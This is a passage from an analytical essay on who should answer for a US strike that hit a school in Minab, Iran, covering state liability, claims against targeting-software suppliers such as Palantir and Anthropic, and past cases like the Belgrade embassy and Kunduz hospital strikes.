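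Crootof proposes a system of "war torts" to fill this gap. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. She first made the proposal in a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, which she feared could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. She later extended it to all weapons. States would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful.

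If such a system covered Minab, a family would have to show that an American missile had killed their child. They would not need to prove that anyone was reckless, or find out whether the fault lay with the DIA, Central Command or Maven. But the state might then pay without explaining what went wrong. One of the designs Crootof considers would reduce this risk by letting victims choose between a quick payment from a claims commission and a lawsuit before a tribunal, which could establish what happened. She also expects a central register of claims to reveal patterns of error.

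*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes a scheme that a country could adopt on its own. For about eighty years, the United States has required employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors harmed by the hazards of war. Under the proposal, states would offer similar compensation to any civilian harmed by their military operations. Such a scheme would be easier to set up than an international body, but the state that caused the harm would control the budget and the rules.

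Existing American payments, by contrast, create no right to compensation for an attack. The Foreign Claims Act lets the military pay for damage it causes abroad, such as in a road accident, but excludes combat. For combat deaths, commanders can make a condolence payment, which expresses sympathy and admits no legal fault. *Responsibility to Pay* (Tracy, 2007) described the payments in Iraq as small and voluntary, and argued that countries fighting wars of choice should have a legal duty to compensate victims. Donilon and colleagues call today's domestic systems "inconsistent, incomplete, and arbitrary."

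*Costs of War* is harsher. It treats condolence payments as a weapons system because commanders used them to limit the damage that civilian deaths did to their campaigns. A grieving family may need the money whatever the commander's motive. The more serious legal problem is that the family has no enforceable claim if the commander refuses to pay.

### Why the state may never have to answer

West argues that fears of an accountability gap are overblown, because command responsibility and state responsibility together cover the use of AI. This is largely right as a description of the rules. Holland Michel's *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) examines how far armed forces apply such rules in practice. His "accountability surface" is the degree to which people in an organisation can be held accountable for undue harm, and he expects automation to shrink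 it. Claims against states have an even more basic weakness, because there is no court that can hear them.

State immunity generally prevents one country's courts from hearing lawsuits against another country over what its armed forces did in war. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing lawsuits over Nazi war crimes. Victims' families could try to sue in the United States, but the US government also has immunity in its own courts unless Congress waives it. The main law that allows negligence claims against the US government excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country.

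American judges are also reluctant to second-guess military decisions. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, saying the link was false. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because it considered the justification for the attack a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. A court would probably dismiss a lawsuit over Minab too.

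Iran could bring a claim, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, during a case Nicaragua had brought against it, and in 2018 it announced it was ending a treaty that Iran had used to bring claims. The UN Security Council could act, but the United States has a veto. Fact-finding bodies can investigate without American consent, as the UN mission on Iran did, but they cannot compel payment. Rona thinks the state is as unlikely as the individuals to face consequences.

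Secrecy weakens claims in any forum. The military holds nearly all the evidence about why it missed the school, and in American courts the government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm national security. A war torts system would overcome these obstacles only if states agreed to create it, and the states most likely to owe money have the least reason to join.

### Whether individuals would escape

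Critics can object that institutional liability lets the people responsible off too lightly. Taxpayers would pay the compensation, while a commander who bypassed a warning might keep their post and pension. The institution could also come to treat payments as a routine cost of war.

A state that pays compensation can still punish individuals. The Commission's articles expressly leave individual responsibility unaffected, and the Rome Statute does the same for state responsibility. Human Rights Watch demands both reparation and prosecutions for Minab. Crootof compares this combination to domestic law, under which one act can lead to both a criminal conviction and an order to pay damages. It would also let families receive compensation without waiting for a trial that might never take place.

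Punishment alone would also leave the causes of many misses in place. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examined more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties and found that many errors came from recurring failures in the system. In a part of the article she wrote alone, Hathaway argues that wider criminal liability will not fix these failures. She would put more emphasis on a state's legal duty to correct the systems that cause them.

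The objection still has some force in practice, because a government might offer money to end demands for an investigation. This is easier if outsiders cannot see who did what.

### What the institution would have to record

Woodcock and Dorsey warn that AI makes it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. A miss is especially hard to trace because an ordinary log shows what the software displayed but not what it left out. Investigators would need to reconstruct what the software could have found at the time. The table lists the minimum records they would need and what each could help establish about Minab.

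| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every change to a target's entry, every rejected request for a change, and the date of the images used in each review | Whether reviewers looked at recent pictures or confirmed the old description without them |
| The databases the software could search, with a copy of their contents at the time | Whether Maven could have found the 2019 note |
| The software's version and settings, and the items it scored too low to display | Whether the system compared the record with new images, and what it did with the result |
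| What each person saw, and why they dismissed any warning | Whether anyone who approved the strike knew that the intelligence was old |
| Staff numbers, deadlines and the number of targets per reviewer | Whether anyone had time for a proper check |

West's advice to commanders supports several of these requirements. She wants them to know how often staff update a system's data and how the system weighs new information against old. She also recommends reviewing the system's performance after each operation. Such reviews would find only the misses that led to an attack. To estimate how many other misses remain, the military would also have to check a random sample of target records against recent images.

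Outsiders also need a way to see the records. West draws on a declaration endorsed by more than 50 states, which calls for documentation that defence personnel can audit but does not provide for access by anyone else. Khan obtained the casualty assessments only by suing the Pentagon. She and Hathaway found that some strike logs were incomplete or inaccurate and that units sometimes investigated themselves. Armed forces could give the full records to an independent inspector with security clearance and publish a version without the secret details.

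Records of past decisions will not help much if nobody knew whose job it was to act. Holland Michel recommends that armed forces list in advance the ways a system and its users might fail, and decide who would answer for each. For a targeting platform, that list would have to include a record ten years out of date.

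## The view that the companies that build the systems should answer

A state can usually block a lawsuit over a wartime strike by claiming immunity. The companies that built its software have no sovereign immunity of their own, and their design choices may have helped to hide the information that the analysis missed. Some critics therefore want these companies to be held accountable. The moral case is strong if a company knew of a weakness and did not disclose it, but American law protects military contractors almost as well as it protects the government.

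### What a supplier knows and controls

An officer who sees only what the software displays can't tell how often it leaves something out. The supplier can find out by running the software on cases with known answers. Anthropic, for example, has tested language models on intelligence tasks that use synthetic social media posts. A typical test case contained about 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce its assessment. Anthropic warns that the posts are not fully realistic and treats the results only as a rough comparison of the models. An officer who uses such a model for its speed is unlikely to read all the posts, and so has to rely on someone else's measurements of what it misses.

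Outsiders can test these systems too. The testing company Vals AI ran simulations in which a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrongly labelled a primary school in Iran as a target 69% to 72% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026).

A supplier also influences whether a record's date appears beside the target and what the user sees when two sources conflict. It can often change these features after delivery. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief called Maven Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". A company that supplies software this way normally continues to maintain and update it, whereas the maker of an artillery shell has no control over the shell after the sale.

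However, the military also has its own knowledge, such as how old its records are, and the most widely quoted figures on Maven's accuracy came from the Pentagon. A supplier is most clearly to blame when it knew about a weakness and its customer did not.

### Platform, model and data

Several companies may have supplied parts of one system. The platform maker, which for Maven is Palantir, decides how information from many sources reaches the user. A model maker such as Anthropic trains a general model that others build into their products. A data provider supplies records or images, and an integrator connects the separate systems. One company can fill several of these roles. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Palantir as a data integration and analytics company and as Project Maven's primary industry partner, so Palantir may have been responsible for some of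 the connections between systems as well as the display.

At Minab, a government agency, the DIA, provided the wrong data. It is less clear who should have linked the target database to the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note. An integrator would share the blame if its contract required that link, but not if the military never asked for it or refused access. The public does not know what the contracts required.

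The case against Anthropic, which makes Claude, is weaker on present evidence. Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* adds that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting targets. Anthropic would have more to answer for if Claude had received a warning about old intelligence and left it out of a summary. Even then, the instructions that Palantir or the military gave the model might have caused the omission.

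### What Palantir and Anthropic have said about Minab

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) also cites two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts and who said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of Maven's data. Nothing suggests that Palantir wrote the false description of the school. Its claim that it had no duty to identify deficiencies is harder to assess without the contracts, and the company may still have some responsibility if the government's is only "primary".

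It is unclear why some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records. If Palantir's training or sales material gave them that idea, the company shares the blame for their reliance on a check that may not have existed. According to Torpey, several former senior officers work for Palantir, including some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters. They may have been in a position to notice the misunderstanding, but no public evidence shows that they did.

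Palantir has also taken credit for its part in the war. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted that people would look back on the campaign as the first large-scale combat operation really driven by such technology. He was marketing the company, not admitting fault, but a company that takes credit for the pace of a campaign should expect questions about errors that the pace made harder to catch.

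Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Human approval is a weak safeguard against missed information, because the person approving the strike may never see it. Amodei's lack of knowledge makes it harder to blame Anthropic for this strike, but a company that cannot learn how the military used its model cannot find or correct a fault in that use.

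### When failing to flag old data is a design fault

Under American product liability law, a design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A company can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but these tests are still useful for judging a supplier.

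A company can be held liable for presenting wrong data even when the data came from the government. In 1973 a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska while its crew was using a chart published by Jeppesen. The chart reproduced a faulty landing procedure designed by the Federal Aviation Administration. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, partly because the company could have detected the error and asked the agency to correct it.

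The comparison with Palantir is imperfect because Jeppesen sold its charts to airlines that had not designed the procedure, while Maven's military users belong to the same government that owns the records. Palantir could fairly expect the Pentagon to know how old its own intelligence is, but the officer looking at the screen may not know, even if someone at the DIA does.

The blame therefore depends on what the platform received and what its maker had promised.

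| What happened to the information | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|
| The database marked a record as old, and the platform dropped the warning | The platform maker, unless the military chose to leave the warning out |
| The platform displayed the warning, and staff ignored it | The staff and their commanders |
| The record had a date but no warning, and the platform hid the date | The platform maker and the officials who accepted the design |
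| No connected source suggested that the building had changed | The military, or an integrator that failed to make a promised connection |
| The supplier told staff that the platform checked for old records, and it did not | The supplier |

Palantir's share of the blame therefore depends heavily on whether Maven displayed the warnings in the target databases, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

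After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work who spoke to Bloomberg. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before the war, though perhaps not that Palantir should have known it was needed. Similarly, under American rules of evidence, a claimant cannot use a later improvement to prove that the original design was defective, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies this.

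### Why an American court would probably dismiss a claim

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
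2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

If the Pentagon had approved a detailed design for Maven that did not check the age of records, Palantir could probably satisfy the first two conditions. It might fail the third if it said nothing despite knowing that staff wrongly believed the check existed. The Court included this duty to warn because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to hide risks. But the duty covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about, so a company that never tested for stale data could still use the defence.

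Even a company that lost this defence could rely on the combatant activities exception. Congress wrote the exception to protect the government from claims over wartime combat, and courts have extended it to contractors. The closest precedent is *Koohi v. United States* (1992). A US warship had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and victims' families sued the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air defence system, alleging that the system was defective. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, reasoning that if the armed forces owe no duty of care to people they attack in combat, their weapon suppliers should not owe one either.

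A decision support system does not fire anything, so a claimant could argue that supplying one is not a combatant activity. That argument would be difficult to make about Maven because officers used it to select the targets. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), another appeals court extended the exception to contractors working under military command at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The protection is less secure if a contractor disobeyed the military's instructions. That was the allegation in *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case that reached the Supreme Court and concerned a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan.

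Contractors can also claim derivative immunity for work that the government lawfully authorised and directed, but not if they exceeded their authority. A claim against a contractor could also fail because judges are reluctant to review military decisions or because the government can withhold secrets.

These barriers can be overcome. In 2024 a Virginia jury ordered the contractor CACI, which had supplied interrogators at Abu Ghraib, to pay $42 million to three former detainees. They had sued sixteen years earlier under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners bring certain claims for violations of international law. But their case was about deliberate abuse, and careless software design would be a much weaker basis for such a claim.

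The government could sue a supplier for breach of contract without facing most of these obstacles. If a company had lied about what its software could do, the False Claims Act would also let a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf. There is no public evidence that Palantir lied. Neither kind of lawsuit would compensate the families in Minab, and the Pentagon may be reluctant to sue a company it depends on.

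### Complicity in a war crime

A supplier that knowingly helps someone commit a crime can be complicit in it, but courts disagree about whether a prosecutor must prove more than knowledge. Under the case law of the Yugoslav tribunal, the helper must know that their acts assist the crime. The Rome Statute's ordinary rule on aiding also requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A company that sells software for profit will rarely have that purpose. The International Criminal Court also cannot try companies, only individuals such as their executives.

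National courts have convicted suppliers on the basis of what they knew. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government a chemical used to make mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

Nothing public suggests that anyone at Palantir or Anthropic knew the target at Minab was a school or that an unlawful attack was likely. There may also have been no crime to assist, since lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough for one. But if a company repeatedly learns from inquiries that officers use its software to approve unchecked targets, and keeps supplying it unchanged, its claim of ignorance becomes less believable.

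The accusations over Gaza rely more on this kind of continuing support. Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, wrote that Palantir expanded its support for the Israeli military after October 2023. *The Purge Palantir Campaign* (Hammond, 2026), an article promoting a campaign against the company, quotes her finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir had provided predictive policing technology and core defence infrastructure. Palantir has denied any involvement in Israel's Lavender system. Albanese's finding is not a court judgment, and general support for an army does not prove that a company knowingly assisted a particular crime.

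### Claims against suppliers so far

No lawsuit against a software supplier over Minab appears to have become public by early December 2026. On 22 November, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) that the Iranian government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. It described the cases as concerning the American attack and did not identify Palantir or Anthropic as a defendant. European judges would not have to apply the American contractor defences, but they would need jurisdiction over the company and access to evidence that the Pentagon controls.

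In a case related to Gaza, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025 about Microsoft's processing of Israeli military surveillance data. Because the complaint was about privacy law, the council did not have to prove that the software caused a particular death, but the complaint also could not establish who was responsible for a strike.

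Congress may get answers from suppliers before any court does. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and are preparing to investigate Palantir's government contracts. The company received nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025. It has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, who says his role is advisory and does not include lobbying. A committee could ask for the Maven contracts and training material but could not order Palantir to compensate anyone.

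### Who may set limits on use

If suppliers must answer for harm, they may reasonably want to refuse uses they consider unsafe. Anthropic, which had a July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, tried to do so by restricting the use of its systems for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, whose January 2026 strategy called for contracts that allow any lawful use, disputed these restrictions and then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes the dispute as one over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on military AI.

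The military objects that an elected government and its officers should decide how to fight, especially since they remain legally accountable for the result. A supplier may also lack the classified information needed to judge a particular use. Wei and Shu develop this objection in a conceptual paper, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026). They warn that, even without bad intent, a company could change a model's behaviour through an update, make it refuse some requests or withdraw its service. They want the state to control which version it uses, what limits apply, what records it keeps and who approves an action, and to be able to replace any supplier's model.

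Officials had similar fears. The government claimed that Anthropic might disable or modify Claude during military operations, according to a summary in the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026). The summary does not indicate that this had happened. Pirate Wires reports that the administration became more concerned because an update had crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Microsoft did cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers.

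The Anthropic dispute also showed that a supplier's refusal has less effect when competitors will accept the work. US forces reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic (Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). OpenAI quickly reached a deal with the Pentagon, and xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. By October, Sankar was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though he had a commercial interest in making the change sound easy.

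Anthropic's two restrictions would probably not have prevented the Minab strike, because a person approved the target and the software was not being used for domestic surveillance. A supplier could do more about this kind of miss by telling its customer how often the software overlooks a changed building and by showing the age of each record. Neither step would give the company control over military decisions, just as aircraft makers tell an air force how fast a plane can safely fly without deciding where it goes.

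Wei and Shu's proposal would also shift some responsibility back to the state. A military that chooses the version, sets the warnings and controls the records has less reason to blame the supplier for those choices. The military would still depend on the supplier to disclose weaknesses that the military's own tests had missed.

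## Who was punished after earlier intelligence failures

American forces hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and an aid worker's car in Kabul in 2021, each time believing they were attacking something else. No one stood trial over any of the three strikes. The CIA fired one employee over Belgrade, 22 other people received lesser penalties over Belgrade or Kunduz, and the Pentagon penalised no one for Kabul. Israel's intelligence services made a different kind of error when they failed to warn in time of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that failure ended the careers of several generals.

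### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three people and wounded 27, according to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for Congress. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply directorate about 300 metres away.

CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress that July in testimony the agency published as *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The agency had the directorate's street address, but the air force needed coordinates. An intelligence officer worked them out using three maps and a land navigation method that gives only an approximate position. None of the maps showed the directorate's building, and the coordinates the officer produced were those of the embassy.

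Staff then searched several databases for protected sites near the target. All of them still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report contained the correct address, but no one had entered it in the databases. Reviewers checked the target's coordinates only against the entry an analyst at the national mapping agency had made in the database, a check Tenet called circular.

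One officer came close to stopping the strike. He had learned of the target by chance and remembered seeing, years before, that the directorate was a block away. Three days before the bombing he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found supporting information. He did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he discovered the building was on that night's list. He reached another officer in Naples, but the aircraft was already on its way, and people there understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target. No senior manager who could have intervened heard of the problem.

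The CIA's inspector general investigated the bombing of the Chinese embassy, and an internal accountability board then considered penalties. In October 1999 the board sent back 13 questions, which the agency later released, with many words blacked out, as *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The board asked who had expressed uncertainty about the location, why someone had not told a supervisor about the doubts on the day of the bombing, and whether anyone had told a senior manager that the agency needed explicit targeting procedures. These are sensible questions for assigning blame, because the answers would show what each person knew and whom they told.

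Eleven months after the bombing, the CIA fired a mid-level employee and gave six others, including a senior officer and four managers, warnings or letters of reprimand. The letters barred them from raises and promotions for a year, Swan (2000) reported for Voice of America in *CIA-Embassy*. Tenet praised the officer who had raised doubts, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) lists eight officers sanctioned rather than seven, one of them fired.

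A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats for the failure of a system. Another CIA employee sued, arguing that the agency had "falsely blamed" middle and lower ranks and that his boss could have prevented the bombing by consulting people who knew Belgrade, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. Tenet's testimony partly supports these complaints. He called the inadequate databases the "critical linchpin" of the failure and said the intelligence agencies had diverted staff and attention from maintaining them for too long. All the announced penalties went to CIA employees, although the DIA and the mapping agency later set up new procedures for urgent database updates. Tenet told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the intelligence failure, and he remained director until 2004.

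The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead in August 1999, and called the payment "voluntary" to avoid admitting legal liability. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, which Congress had not yet approved by the following April. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. Dumbaugh notes that the property agreement presumed China would stop asking for an explanation, an apology or the punishment of those responsible. But China rejected the American account again in April 2000 and repeated its demand for punishment.

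The reforms were narrow. Government agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and in future wars the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were. Neither measure would have revealed that part of an Iranian naval base had become a school.

### Kunduz, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders. The crew meant to hit a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Unlike in Belgrade, the critical information was in the right database. The charity had given US officials the hospital's coordinates, and the military had entered them correctly on its no-strike list, according to the US Central Command memo *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. But the crew had no ready access to the list.

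*Centcom Commander*, a Pentagon news report (Garamone, 2016), describes how this happened. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, before the crew had received the information on protected sites. The satellite radio that could have delivered it then failed. After someone fired a missile at the aircraft, the crew flew several miles away, and from there their system placed the coordinates of the Taliban building in an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the ground troops' description and chose the hospital.

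General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that November that the system pointed to the correct building once the aircraft had moved closer. By then the crew trusted the description of the target more than the coordinates, though automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, would have led them to the right building.

The charity's staff began calling US officials at about 2:19 a.m., eleven minutes after the firing started, and the strike ended at about 2:38. The investigators judged that several US personnel responded inadequately during those 19 minutes. They counted at least 30 deaths. The charity later raised the number to 42, and the head of Central Command also used that figure when he announced the results.

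Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the inquiry and interviewed more than 65 witnesses. Central Command published a redacted version in April 2016, less than seven months after the strike, whereas the Minab inquiry was still secret after nearly nine months. Campbell concluded that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He did not consider this a war crime, because the military normally reserves that term for intentional acts. Doctors Without Borders replied that a grave breach of the law does not have to be intentional.

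The military disciplined 16 people, including a two-star general, members of the aircrew and special forces soldiers, The Washington Times (2016) reported. Commanders suspended one officer from command and ordered them out of Afghanistan, and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining. No one faced a court martial, although according to the memo, a reprimand can prevent an officer's promotion.

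Central Command reported condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, and $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital (CENTCOM, 2016). The condolence payments were $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*.

Afterwards the military began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off. This was the most useful reform in any of the American cases because crews no longer depended on a radio link to get the list. But the reported penalties went to people involved in the operation, and nothing public suggests that anyone was held accountable for the earlier decision to let gunships fly without the list on board.

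### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an employee of a California-based aid group, along with two other men and seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, and the military expected another attack.

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, gave a detailed timeline at a press briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). His forces received more than 60 reports of threats in 36 hours, and a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. As many as six drones were watching a compound linked to the local branch of Islamic State when Ahmadi's white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The team followed the car for eight hours, saw men collect a bag, unload jugs and load packages, and concluded that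 the packages were explosives. One of Ahmadi's stops was an office of his employer.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, later found that confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes, had contributed to the Kabul drone strike. He also found that the video showed at least one child two minutes before the launch. The operators missed the child, though he thought the image was not "100 percent obvious" even to investigators with plenty of time, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

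McKenzie told reporters in the same briefing that this "was not a rushed strike" and that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to study the target properly. Both statements can be true, since analysts often watch a suspect for days. But the lack of time makes the mistake easier to excuse, while the claim that the strike wasn't rushed makes it harder.

Military analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours assessed that at least three children were dead, according to New York Times reporting cited by Common Dreams. Defence officials continued to defend the strike publicly until 17 September, after The New York Times had published its own investigation. Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and concluded that no one had broken the law. The Department of Defense released a short fact sheet, *Investigation into 29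 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), but the report itself remained classified, as did the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). Central Command later released 66 partly redacted pages of its first inquiry in response to a freedom of information request, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

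McKenzie had said that he was "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome". Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked two senior commanders to decide whether anyone should face consequences, and accepted their view that no one should. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) identifies them as the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command. McKenzie, who led Central Command, therefore advised on discipline for a strike he had called his own responsibility. He stayed in his post until the following spring.

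The Pentagon pledged in October 2021 to pay Ahmadi's relatives (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. pledges to pay relatives of Afghan civilians killed in drone strike*, 2021). It still had not paid them in May 2023, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023). Nine months later, officials would not say whether they had paid (Washington Examiner, *US gives no answer on relocations, compensation for drone strike victims' family*, 2024).

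### Israel, 7 October 2023

Hamas and allied groups attacked southern Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence already had much of the information it needed. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that officials had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, which they code-named "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

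Young women soldiers who monitored the border cameras also reported unusual training near the fence, and survivors and relatives say officers dismissed their reports. The Israeli broadcaster Kan later described a Unit 8200 document from 19 September 2023, less than three weeks before the attack, about Hamas exercises in raiding army posts and taking 200 to 250 hostages.

The army published summaries of its own inquiries in February 2025. It found that it had misjudged Hamas's intentions and underestimated its abilities, because officers believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. The domestic security service, Shin Bet, acknowledged in March that it had received versions of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated them as a serious threat. During the night before the attack, the services noticed through technical surveillance that dozens of Israeli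 SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Senior officers discussed this and other warning signs and decided that they did not justify a full alert.

Israel had come to depend on technology at the border. In 2021 it completed a barrier with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. During the attack, Hamas used drones to disable many of the cameras and communications towers. The New York Times also reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. People decided where to put soldiers and what intelligence to collect, and neither decision required AI.

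The claim that AI itself caused the failure comes mainly from commentators and former officers. It focuses on the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, who had written a book under his initials about combining human and machine intelligence. His critics say he favoured engineers and data tools over Arabic speakers and experts on Hamas. That may have weakened the unit's judgment, but one of its own analysts wrote the most accurate warning, and no published inquiry has shown that software caused it to be overlooked. Former officers made a narrower criticism to The Washington Post in 2024, saying that changes in the unit had made it harder for analysts to take warnings directly to senior commanders. This fits the analyst's experience better, though it is more about how the unit was organised than about its algorithms.

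Sariel resigned in September 2024 and said he had not fulfilled his task. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, had announced his resignation in April, and the commander of the Gaza division followed in June. In January 2025 the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, and the general in charge of the southern front announced their resignations. Halevi's successor dismissed several former commanders from the reserves that November and reprimanded other senior officers. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu did not resign, and through 2025 his government resisted calls for an independent state commission of inquiry.

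### Whom the penalties reached

| Case | Where the fact was lost | Inquiry and publication | Penalties | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | The databases had the embassy's old address, and a late doubt did not reach senior managers | CIA inspector general and accountability board; public testimony | One CIA employee fired, six warned or reprimanded | $4.5 million to victims; $28 million agreed for the building |
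| Kunduz, 2015 | The hospital was on the no-strike list, which the crew could not readily consult | Three outside generals; redacted report | 16 people, including a general; no trials | $6,000 per death, $3,000 per injury; $5.7 million for the hospital |
| Kabul, 2021 | Observers misread an aid worker's movements and missed a child on the video | Air Force inspector general; fact sheet and, later, extracts from an earlier inquiry | None | Promised in 2021, unconfirmed in February 2024 |
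| Israel, 2023 | Officers dismissed analysts' and observers' warnings | Army and Shin Bet; summaries | Resignations up to the chief of staff, later dismissals from the reserves | State benefits for victims of attacks, which do not depend on official fault |

Belgrade resembles Minab most closely, since in both cases an old record misled everyone who relied on it. The Belgrade penalties fell on people who prepared and reviewed the target, but apparently not on anyone who maintained the databases or on the leaders who had moved staff away from that work. Tenet told Congress that people in the agencies already saw database work as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated". Punishing junior database staff might make those jobs even harder to fill, so it would be fairer to start with those who decided how many people to assign to the work.

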